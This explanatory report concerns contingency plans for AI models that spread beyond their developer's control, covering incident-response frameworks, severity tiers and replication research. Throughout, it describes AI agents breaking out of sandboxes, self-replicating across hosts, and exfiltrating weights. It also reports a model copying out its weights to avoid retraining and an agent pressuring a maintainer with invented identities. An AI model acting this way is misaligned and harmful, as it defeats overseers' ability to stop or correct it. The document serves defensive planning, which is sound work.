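# Contingency plans for an AI model that spreads beyond its developer's control

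## What a contingency plan for an escaped model is

A contingency plan for an escaped model is a written procedure for responding when an artificial intelligence model has begun to run and spread on computers that its developer does not control. The plan sets out in advance who acts, on what evidence, how fast and with what powers. Researchers have written far more about preventing such an event than about what to do once it has happened. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for the most extreme emergencies of this kind, Gruetzemacher (2026) dates most of the directly relevant work to the previous year.

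### Weights, computing power, agents and test environments

A modern AI model is stored as a file containing a huge set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without permission, and can also change it. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, pointed out that someone with the weights might undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

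A model file does nothing until a computer runs it. In practice, running a large model takes specialised chips, often many at once, in a data centre that somebody owns and somebody pays for. An escaped copy still needs a place to run, so much of the planning depends on who controls that place.

An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account, so it can carry out a long task with little supervision. The software shows the model the current situation, the model returns an action, the software performs it, and the loop repeats. The software and the model can run on different computers, so an agent can act on a computer on another continent while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers.

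Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are computers where an agent may act freely but should not be able to reach anything outside.

### What counts as an escape

"External propagation" here means an emergency in which copies of a model, or agents running it, operate and spread on computers the developer does not control. No published plan appears to use the phrase. Most writers speak of "rogue" AI, exfiltration or loss of control, often without saying which of several quite different events they mean.

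One of those events is a breakout, in which an agent gets past the limits of its test environment and acts on outside systems while its model still runs on the developer's servers. The agent can do serious damage, but the developer can stop it by switching off those servers. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorts rogue behaviour into four types and counts two as having already happened: breaking out of a confined environment and breaking into somebody else's. In October 2026 he still called the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". External propagation falls under full escape.

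Theft is a different case because the thieves decide where the model runs and for how long, and the developer faces a crime with a human culprit. Stolen weights stored on a drive are not running or spreading, but they could start to do both if the thief releases agents that run on them. A sensible plan therefore treats theft as one way external propagation could begin.

In an open release, a developer deliberately gives up control of a model by publishing its weights for anyone to download, so the model has not escaped. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) leaves openly released models out of its response framework because the restrictions it proposes are "largely unenforceable" once the weights are public. A developer is in much the same practical position after an escape, although nobody chose to release the model.

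Whether external propagation counts as "loss of control" depends on the definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compares two official ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" is enough. The 2025 International AI Safety Report required "no clear path to regaining control", but did not make clear whether a very costly recovery would count. The 2026 edition's definition, which Gruetzemacher adopts, resolved this by requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel chose a looser definition, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, under which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system.

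If a few copies turn up on a rented server and the hosting company wipes it the same evening, the European definition plausibly covers the case, because the developer could not shut the copies down for some hours. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not cover it in either edition. A plan that took effect only when the stricter definition was met would start too late, since acting on the first evening is meant to keep recovery easy.

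### What a playbook contains

The form of these plans comes from cybersecurity, particularly from SP 800-61, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handbook on responding to computer incidents. The current revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes an organisation's incident-response policy from its playbooks. The policy sets out what counts as an incident, how to judge its severity, and which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. A playbook turns the policy into steps for one kind of situation.

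A usable playbook entry for an escaped model has five parts. Suppose a cloud company tells a developer that a customer's account seems to be running a copy of an unreleased model. Once confirmed, the report is the trigger. It places the incident in a severity tier, and the tier determines the actions, perhaps suspending every agent that had access to the weights and asking the cloud company to freeze the account. The entry also names a person with the authority to order these actions at any hour, and it sets a deadline for the decision because the copies may move before a late one is made.

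Published examples rarely have all five. O'Brien and colleagues work through an example for biological weapons. The trigger is demonstrable evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The action is an emergency meeting and a decision to restrict the model to customers whose safety depends on it and move everyone else to an older version. The example has no deadline and doesn't name who makes the decision. They insist that a company's plan must settle who decides, but they decline to recommend how.

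An AI system that fails usually has to be contained before anyone understands why it failed. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause can take weeks. It wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system during the investigation.

### The incident-response cycle

Playbooks are part of a larger incident response cycle. Revision 2 of the NIST handbook (2012) described it as a loop of four phases. Revision 3 (April 2025) reorganized the same work under the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework.

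| Phase in revision 2 | Functions in revision 3 | What it would mean for an escaped model |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Writing the playbook, guarding the weights, holding drills |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, plus the improvement part of Identify | Noticing a copy outside and confirming what it is |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, plus the improvement part of Identify | Cutting copies off, deleting them, restarting normal work |
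| Post-incident activity | The improvement part of Identify | Finding the cause and changing the plan |

According to Nelson and colleagues, incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. By 2025 they were frequent, and recovery could take weeks or months. Revision 3 therefore spreads the work across the whole organisation and tells responders to pass on lessons as they learn them. It also leaves out detailed technical instructions because NIST no longer thinks it can keep them current in a single document.

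Writers on AI have mostly kept the older cycle. O'Brien and colleagues built on revision 2 in 2023, and Gruetzemacher still maps his steps onto it in 2026, a year after NIST replaced it. This has some merit, because the old phase names keep containment and eradication apart. Gruetzemacher calls eradication "threat neutralization" and argues that lifting containment before neutralization is complete returns everyone to the starting point. One overlooked copy of a model may be enough for it to start spreading again.

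The borrowed cycle may fit badly in other ways. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists findings from a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. Isolating one machine, the standard first move against an intruder, may not stop an agent that has access to many connected services. Investigators may also fail to reproduce what happened, since an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions.

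### Control incidents and near misses

The US government published official definitions for part of this subject on 16 October 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices from NIST and two other agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which is short for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI, because an executive order told them to, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term applies regardless of how capable the system is.

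In their definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep it under human oversight. No outsider has to be harmed, so an agent that disables its own monitoring inside the developer's network qualifies. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, it would probably be a near miss if engineers discovered that a sandbox had an open internet connection all week, which the agent happened not to use.

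"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. This excludes two familiar kinds of attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. In a backdoored model, somebody has deliberately built in a hidden way to make it misbehave. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. They do not argue for this at length, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* offers the most likely rationale, which is that the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. When an attacker gave the instructions, responders can look for the attacker and use established methods for dealing with attacks.

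In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga called the exclusion a blind spot for the organisations that agents end up harming. He sells security, but his objection is sound, and it applies more strongly to external propagation than to most incidents. Copies that spread because of an injected instruction spread just as far as copies that spread without one, and in the first hours nobody may know whether there was such an instruction. A company that used "control incident" as its trigger for responding to an escape would have to establish the cause before it could act. A better trigger is the presence of a copy running where it should not be.

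### The AI system as the source of the incident

The agencies also explain how their new category, the control incident, differs from a cybersecurity incident. Under the US statutory definition, a cybersecurity incident endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or breaches security rules. The AI system is the source of a control incident, not the target. One event can be both: if an agent breaks into another company's network, the developer has a control incident and the victim has a cybersecurity incident. But an agent can also make unauthorised payments, contact outsiders or move physical machinery without attacking a computer.

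As late as May 2026, incidents that an AI system starts on its own had no obvious place in NIST's thinking. Nelson's slides for a workshop that month, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), gave AI three roles in an incident: victim, deceiver and force-multiplier. The last two serve a human attacker or defender, and none of the three covers an AI system that starts the incident itself.

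The change of role alters what responders can do. A company under ordinary attack controls the damaged machines but has no power over the attacker. When an agent misbehaves on its developer's servers, the developer controls the logs, the agent's instructions and the off switch, though the damage may be on someone else's network. The developer loses most of that control in external propagation. It still knows the model better than anyone, but other people own the machines and the records of what the copies are doing on them.

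### From "deployment corrections" to the plans of 2026

The first detailed framework could not handle this loss of advantage. In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that developers prepare to restrict a model after releasing it, with measures ranging from blocking single users to complete shutdown. They divided the work into four stages.

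- In preparation, the company works out which threats it faces, sets triggers, writes a response plan and settles who decides.
- Monitoring and analysis means watching how the model behaves and how people use it, then sorting real incidents from false alarms.
- Execution covers judging severity, applying the restriction, moving customers to fallback systems and alerting government.
- Recovery and follow-up restores service and feeds what the company learned into the next plan.

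All of this assumes that customers reach the model through an interface the developer can close. The paper acknowledges that corrections work only while the model remains under the organisation's control. In one of its invented scenarios, the weights of one company's model leak, and users employ that model to defeat the safeguards on a second company's more capable one. The second company withdraws its own model, but nobody recalls the leaked one. Instead, the second company obtains a copy and trains its defences against it. The paper also classes copying out weights as an irreversible act, which is part of its case for letting automatic systems block some actions without waiting for a person.

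If-then commitments came out of the same period. The Carnegie Endowment's primer gives the form: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays until they are. In its main example, the tripwire is a model able to coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model may release it only where determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If the developer can do neither, it should not keep the model. A contingency plan also pairs a condition with a response agreed beforehand, but its condition is an event in the world rather than a capability found in testing. The storage rule in the example is meant to keep the weights from getting out and doesn't cover what to do if they do.

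Companies adopted the commitments faster than the response plans. Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, examined the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found no detailed, actionable plan in any of them for incidents after release. Anthropic had promised to develop internal procedures for such scenarios but gave no details. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to include AI in existing incident-response doctrine, which led to the May 2026 workshop.

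In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this attack and similar failures at Anthropic. By October, the leaders of several AI companies were privately rehearsing for a runaway system that damages banks, telecommunications or power supplies, according to Axios reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI confirmed that it holds such exercises but said it does not regard the scenarios as inevitable.

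In November 2026, NIST set out plans to revise SP 800-61 again, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. Part B, which NIST has not yet decided to write, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Responding to an escaped model would probably require both.

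## How a model could come to run outside its developer's control

A contingency plan needs a scenario specific enough for planners to say who would notice it and what those people would do next. "The model escapes" is too vague. Planners can make it specific by asking what would have to be true for copies of a model to be running next month on computers the developer doesn't control. There is no agreed answer. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs.

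### Five conditions

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges in the real world. Kinniment and Sato's team later became METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with making rogue replication a distinct class of threat.

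For a contingency plan the parts come to five conditions, and external propagation needs all of them.

- Somebody or something has access to the weights, or at least to running copies of the model.
- There is a way out of the developer's network, either for the weights or for an agent's actions.
- The copies have computing power, with enough memory to hold the model.
- Somebody pays for the computing power, or the copies use machines without the owner's permission.
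- The copies persist after discovery, so they keep running, or start again elsewhere, while people are trying to stop them.

All five conditions must hold for a model to run outside its developer's control, so that outcome is less likely than any one of them. But multiplying their separate odds understates the risk, because the conditions are not independent. Five even chances would multiply to about 3%, but a break-in at somebody else's data centre supplies computing power and removes the need for money in one step, and an agent good enough to manage one condition is probably good at the others too. Defenders need to break only one condition. The first four are mostly for security teams to address before anything happens, and a response plan mainly addresses the fifth. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone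 detects it.

The list deliberately omits motive, which matters a good deal to how likely an escape is but much less to the response. A person can order an agent to spread, and responders would still have to find the copies. Air and colleagues separate an AI system's propensity to replicate from its capability to do so, and the evidence on propensity is mixed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. In an experiment by other researchers, Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate without those documents was 0.5%.

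In the earlier example of a cloud company that reports a suspicious customer account, the conditions might be met as follows. An agent on an internal research project could read the weights. The weights were copied out through a part of the network with no limit on outgoing traffic. One copy is running on rented chips paid for with a stolen card, and nobody knows whether a second copy exists. The planner then knows whom to call (the research team, the network team, the cloud company and the card issuer) and that the first thing to find out is whether there is a second copy.

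### Four variants

The conditions can hold in several combinations, and the combination decides who is able to act.

In the mildest variant, the breakout described earlier, the model stays on the developer's servers, so strictly speaking it has not yet propagated externally. The developer unknowingly supplies and pays for the computing power. The developer can see what the agents did if it keeps good logs and reads them, while the victim sees an intrusion and may not know whose agent is behind it. Only the developer can switch the model off, and it can do so at once. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a breakout of this kind. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the feared next step, in which a model that has left its sandbox copies itself, perhaps along with the company's research code, to an outside server.

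Once a copy of the model runs on rented machines, the cloud company can shut it down by suspending the account, but the developer can only ask the company to do so. To the company, the account looks like thousands of legitimate ones, with a customer, a payment method and some heavily used chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technical readiness of monitoring or restricting the use of computing power at the data centre as high. It rates the readiness of controls built into the chips as low, meaning that not even working prototypes exist.

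When copies run on many hosts, each owner sees at most one machine and can switch off only the copy on it, so somebody has to combine the owners' partial information to see how far the model has spread. Air and colleagues write that there is then "no single off switch", only a growing population of agents that no one owns. The hosts may also be in different countries. Air and colleagues' experiment sent copies to three continents, and The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the team called this a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut down a rogue agent.

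In the last variant, people run the model on purpose. A thief, or anyone who downloads an openly released model, provides the computing power, money and persistence. The people running the model can see it and stop it, and so can a cloud company if they rent its hardware. If they own the hardware, finding and stopping the model may take a police search. The developer can't repair the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that weaknesses in open-weight (openly released) models can't be patched because the defender no longer hosts the weights. Barnett and colleagues mention one remedy, making models that can run only on particular hardware so that leaked weights would be hard to use, but they rate its readiness as low.

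| Variant | Who can see it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the developer's servers act on outside systems | The developer, in its logs; the victim, as an intrusion | The developer, alone and at once |
| One copy on rented machines | The cloud company; the developer, if it noticed the weights leaving | The cloud company |
| Copies on many hosts | Each owner sees one machine; nobody sees all of them | Each owner, one copy at a time |
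| People run stolen or openly released weights | The people running them; a cloud company, if they rent | The same people; a cloud company; police with legal powers |

The developer appears in the last column only in the first row. An incident can also move down the rows within hours, so a plan should record both the current variant and what would move the incident to the next one. For a breakout, that is any sign that the agents could read the weights.

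The table omits one kind of spreading. Air and colleagues mention a 2024 demonstration in which self-replicating hostile text spread from one AI application to another. The models' weights did not move, and each model stayed with its usual operator, who could still turn it off.

### What models have managed in tests

Until 2026 the main evidence came from RepliBench, AISI's set of 20 evaluations. They cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a model on new machines and keeping it there. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of the 20, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best on simplified versions of the early steps, which involve getting money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves and keep their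 access.

News reports of the 60% figure can easily omit AISI's caveat that models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected. RepliBench also scores its tasks separately. Air and colleagues cite the original paper's result that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Outside a test, a model may not get ten tries if any failure might set off an alarm.

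Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. In the basic setup, two machines shared an isolated network, and the second ran a website with one planted weakness and no defences. The researchers told an agent on the first machine to break into the second and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted an attempt as successful only if the new copy answered questions. They ran more than 1,000 experiments.

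Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 (81%). Opus 4 took full control of the target machine in every run but transferred the weights in only 8, compared with 35 for Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement was therefore in installing a model on a new machine, one of the stages where AISI had found models weak.

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4, with a headline rate of 33%, refused more than half the time, and its rate over all runs was 15%. More importantly, the Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 81% therefore measures how often Claude succeeded in deploying another company's model. Only the Qwen runs show a model copying itself, and the best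 result there was 33%, from a version with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) that runs on a single data-centre chip.

In one run, that same small version was given a single instruction and copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy carrying out the next break-in. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

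*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published in October 2026, examines whether small models could spread across internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to complete the same simplified tests by the end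 of 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to showing whether the agents that AI companies already use internally could escape those companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, inside or outside the company. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust, so persistence was the only one of the five conditions missing.

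METR acknowledges weaknesses in its exercise. Any of the companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The assessment covers a month that ended on 16 March 2026, and METR expected robustness to increase substantially in the following months. I would not assume in a plan that persistence is still missing.

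A model's ability to replicate autonomously may not raise an alarm when developers decide whether to release it. Anthropic's safety policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. They also report that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

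### Could a large model hide?

Many security professionals find this less alarming than AI safety researchers do. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports the objections of Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity. He thinks the Palisade study is valuable but compares its test environments to "soft jelly", and he expects much less frightening results in a company network with even medium monitoring. He points out that malware has copied itself between computers for decades, but it is tiny compared with an AI model, and sending 100 gigabytes across a network for every new victim would make an intruder very conspicuous.

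Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had no intrusion detection and kept login details where real websites rarely do, and the agents did not have to find a machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find machines that are reachable, badly defended and equipped with suitable chips. The researchers think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it.

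Money is another obstacle, though how large depends on the model. Renting the single chip that the small Qwen model needs costs $1 to $2 an hour, or at most about $1,500 a month. A hypothetical frontier model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its 1,050 gigabytes of weights. At the prices Air and colleagues give, one copy would cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 a month. A fraudster could raise that much, but the payments would go through a cloud company that can check who is paying, and a hundred copies would cost a hundred times more. However, AISI's models did best at getting money and computing power, though the tests were simplified.

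One counterargument is that conspicuous traffic leads to detection only if somebody is monitoring it, and large transfers and busy chips are routine wherever people work with AI models. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and they cite a 2024 industry figure that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. In their public simulator, as The Decoder describes it, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, with the number doubling roughly every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines, and the researchers present it as an upper limit.

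The other reply is that the model needn't be large. A small model on household devices sends less data, needs no rented chips and runs where hardly anybody looks. It also spreads slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every two days, one copy would become 32 in ten days.

I think the sceptics are right about frontier models but less so about small ones. Larger models can do more, but they are harder to hide and to pay for. For a frontier model, the case most worth planning for in detail is therefore one or two copies on rented machines, where a cloud company can intervene. Many copies on many hosts is more plausible for small models, which can each do less damage but are much harder to remove. A frontier model spreading widely and unnoticed would be the worst case, and it has the least evidence to support it. How long that remains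 true depends partly on how quickly small models improve.

### How long the weights take to leave

A large model's size makes it slow to move as well as conspicuous, and a developer can slow the transfer further by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that store the weights. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, the imaginary model's 1,050 gigabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, would take about 2.3 hours to transfer. With a cap of 10 megabits a second, a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about 9.7 days.

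In the first case, the theft takes a single evening. In the second, it takes more than a week, so the security team has time to notice a steady flow of data that shouldn't be there. If they cut it off on the eighth day, the thief has only part of the file.

The transfer would take more than a week, but the median time to detect an intruder is 10 days. At that median, the last of the weights would have left about seven hours before anybody noticed. The cap helps only if the developer has an alarm that goes off before the transfer finishes, so a planner can choose the cap based on how quickly the team would notice. A team that is confident of noticing within a day needs a cap no higher than about 97 megabits a second for this model. If it would take the team a month, the cap has to be close to 3 megabits a second.

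The example also leaves out a good deal. For instance, the file may be smaller, because engineers routinely compress models by storing each parameter less precisely, which usually reduces quality somewhat. A developer may also have smaller models worth stealing.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,050 GB | 2.3 hours | 9.7 days |
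| The same model at half a byte each | 525 GB | 1.2 hours | 4.9 days |
| The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 26 hours |
| 27 billion parameters, one byte each | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 6 hours |

If a cap on outbound data stretches the transfer of the full frontier model to nine days, the smallest copy can still be transferred in an afternoon. The developer should therefore set the cap according to the size of the smallest copy it wants to protect.

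The arithmetic also holds only if the cap covers everything leaving the network and nobody with the right to change it does so. It doesn't apply to an employee who walks out with a drive, or to copies that the developer has already placed with a cloud partner. The cap also doesn't help when the weights come from somewhere else. In a minority of the successful Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, where it was publicly available, instead of copying it from the machine it was on, though nobody had suggested this. A breakout gets past any practical cap because the model stays where it is and the agent sends only short text instructions to the outside world.

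## Setting severity tiers and triggers

The severity tier an engineer chooses for an incident determines whom she wakes and what she may switch off. For example, she might notice at 2 a.m. that an internal agent is sending data to an address outside the company. If a colleague would choose a different tier on the same evidence, the company's response depends on who is on shift.

Careful wording of the triggers is the best way to prevent disagreement over which tier applies. If the plan's third tier covers "serious unauthorised activity by an agent", one engineer might wait for actual damage before calling the activity serious, while another might count any contact with an outside machine. "An agent has connected to a machine that is not on the approved list" leaves much less room for disagreement, because engineers can check it against the network log.

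*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 Eurasia Review op-ed on military systems, offers another test, which is whether an operation continues after the responsible person has ordered it to stop. In its example, an operator withdraws a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The test doesn't require proof that the system intended to disobey. A developer could adopt it by adding a time limit, so that the trigger is any process still running five minutes after the stop order.

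A company can also measure how consistently its engineers assign tiers by having two of them sort the same past alarms separately. If most of the alarms are trivial, the agreement rate will overstate their consistency. Two people who each picked nine alarms in ten at random for the bottom tier would still agree 82% of the time. The test set should therefore consist mainly of borderline cases.

### Four published schemes

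None of the published severity schemes was meant as a company's tier list for external propagation, and they sort incidents by quite different things.

Gruetzemacher first asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For impossible cases he offers no response plan, only earlier investment in prevention. He divides the other cases by cause into adversarial ones, where an AI system deliberately works against human control, and accidental ones, where people become too dependent on AI systems or the systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. He also sets three classes according to how much infrastructure responders would have to restrict. Class 0 restrictions stay within a single data centre, Class 1 restrictions might extend to cloud regions or parts of the network, and Class 2 means an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power.

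Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the Apollo Research playbook, placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Economic impact served as a proxy for both. They arrived at three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
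- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding when an incident in one country needs an international response. An assessor works through eight questions in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries must coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

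The fourth scheme comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposed warning levels from 0 to 5. The levels run from normal operation, through worrying behaviour seen only in research, to a fundamental breakdown of control with harm at scale.

The last column of the table applies each scheme to the case from earlier sections, in which one copy of a model runs on a rented server. The placements are inferences from the published descriptions.

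| Scheme | Sorts by | Levels | One copy on a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher, May 2026 | Whether people can regain control; cause; infrastructure that responders must restrict | Costly or impossible; accidental or adversarial; Classes 0, 1 and 2 | Class 0, if it counts as loss of control at all |
| Stix and colleagues, November 2025 | Severity and persistence of harm | Deviation, Bounded, Strict | Deviation, if the host removes it quickly |
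| Gomez and colleagues, 2026 | Need for an international response | Escalate, alert, discard | Escalate, because the weights have left the developer |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, February 2026 | How widespread and how serious the warning behaviour is | Levels 0 to 5 | Level 2 or higher, depending on the behaviour |

The same event falls in the lowest tier of two schemes and the highest tier of another. These ratings are compatible, because an incident can be easy to stop and still require contacting another government. But a company that adopted one of the schemes unchanged would get ratings designed for someone else's purposes.

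The first two schemes would also be hard to use during an incident. Gruetzemacher defines each class by the response it merits, so the engineer would have to know the right response before she could choose the class meant to guide it. His framework has no triggers because it leaves out detection and verification. Stix and colleagues warn that their boundaries are inexact and meant to help people discuss loss of control. Their proxy is economic damage, which responders usually learn about only afterwards.

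The schemes disagree in substance only on whether to consider intent. Gruetzemacher's scheme requires knowing whether an AI system is working against its operators, because an adversary adapts to each countermeasure, while an accident stops once somebody breaks the connections that drive it. Gomez and colleagues considered intent as a criterion but rejected it, arguing that assessors can rarely determine it when they first classify an incident and don't need it to decide whether to escalate. They note that the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate. Gomez and colleagues have the stronger argument for triggers. Intent still matters for what responders do next, so the playbook can have them assess it after the first containment step.

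Gruetzemacher's finer sorting of adversarial cases is more useful for external propagation. He describes a "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has just become independent but still relies on computers that responders can identify, and a swarm of unsophisticated copies across cloud services and household devices that is hard to eradicate as a whole. These are close to the two cases that the evidence on replication made most plausible. The word "window" also suggests that the tier should rise the longer a copy goes without being isolated after responders find it, even if nothing else changes.

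### A rating that could have gone three ways

The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) own analysts have shown how far readings of one scheme can diverge. Their *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) rated three recent sets of incidents at Level 2. The first was the attack on Hugging Face. The second was Anthropic's discovery that Claude models had reached three organisations' real systems during tests. The third came from AISI, where an agent in a cyber test tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

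The analysts matched the agent's behaviour in the AISI case to three of IST's warning indicators. They chose Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and all the incidents shared one indicator. But the description of Level 3 includes two or more indicators in the same system, and the description of Level 4 includes three or more in a single case, so another analyst using the same document could have defended either of those levels.

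The description of Level 4 is unclear partly because it joins several conditions with semicolons, so a reader can't tell whether one is enough or all must hold. It also mixes conditions about a single incident with conditions about the state of the world, such as "widespread production incidents". A company can avoid the first problem by writing "any one of the following" above each list of triggers, and the second by rating one incident at a time.

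### How the international criteria did on ten incidents

Unusually, Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on real events. For each of ten documented incidents, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

| Outcome | Incidents |
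|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | A Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Claude; mass production of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; websites that seeded AI training data with propaganda |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
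| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable part, and less well where harm accumulated. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and any one of them might score only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale. The images and the psychological harm each scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. Both cases were rated "escalate" only because a separate criterion allowed the researchers to assess many small harms as one cluster. That result seems to have depended more on their overall judgement than on the scale's written descriptions.

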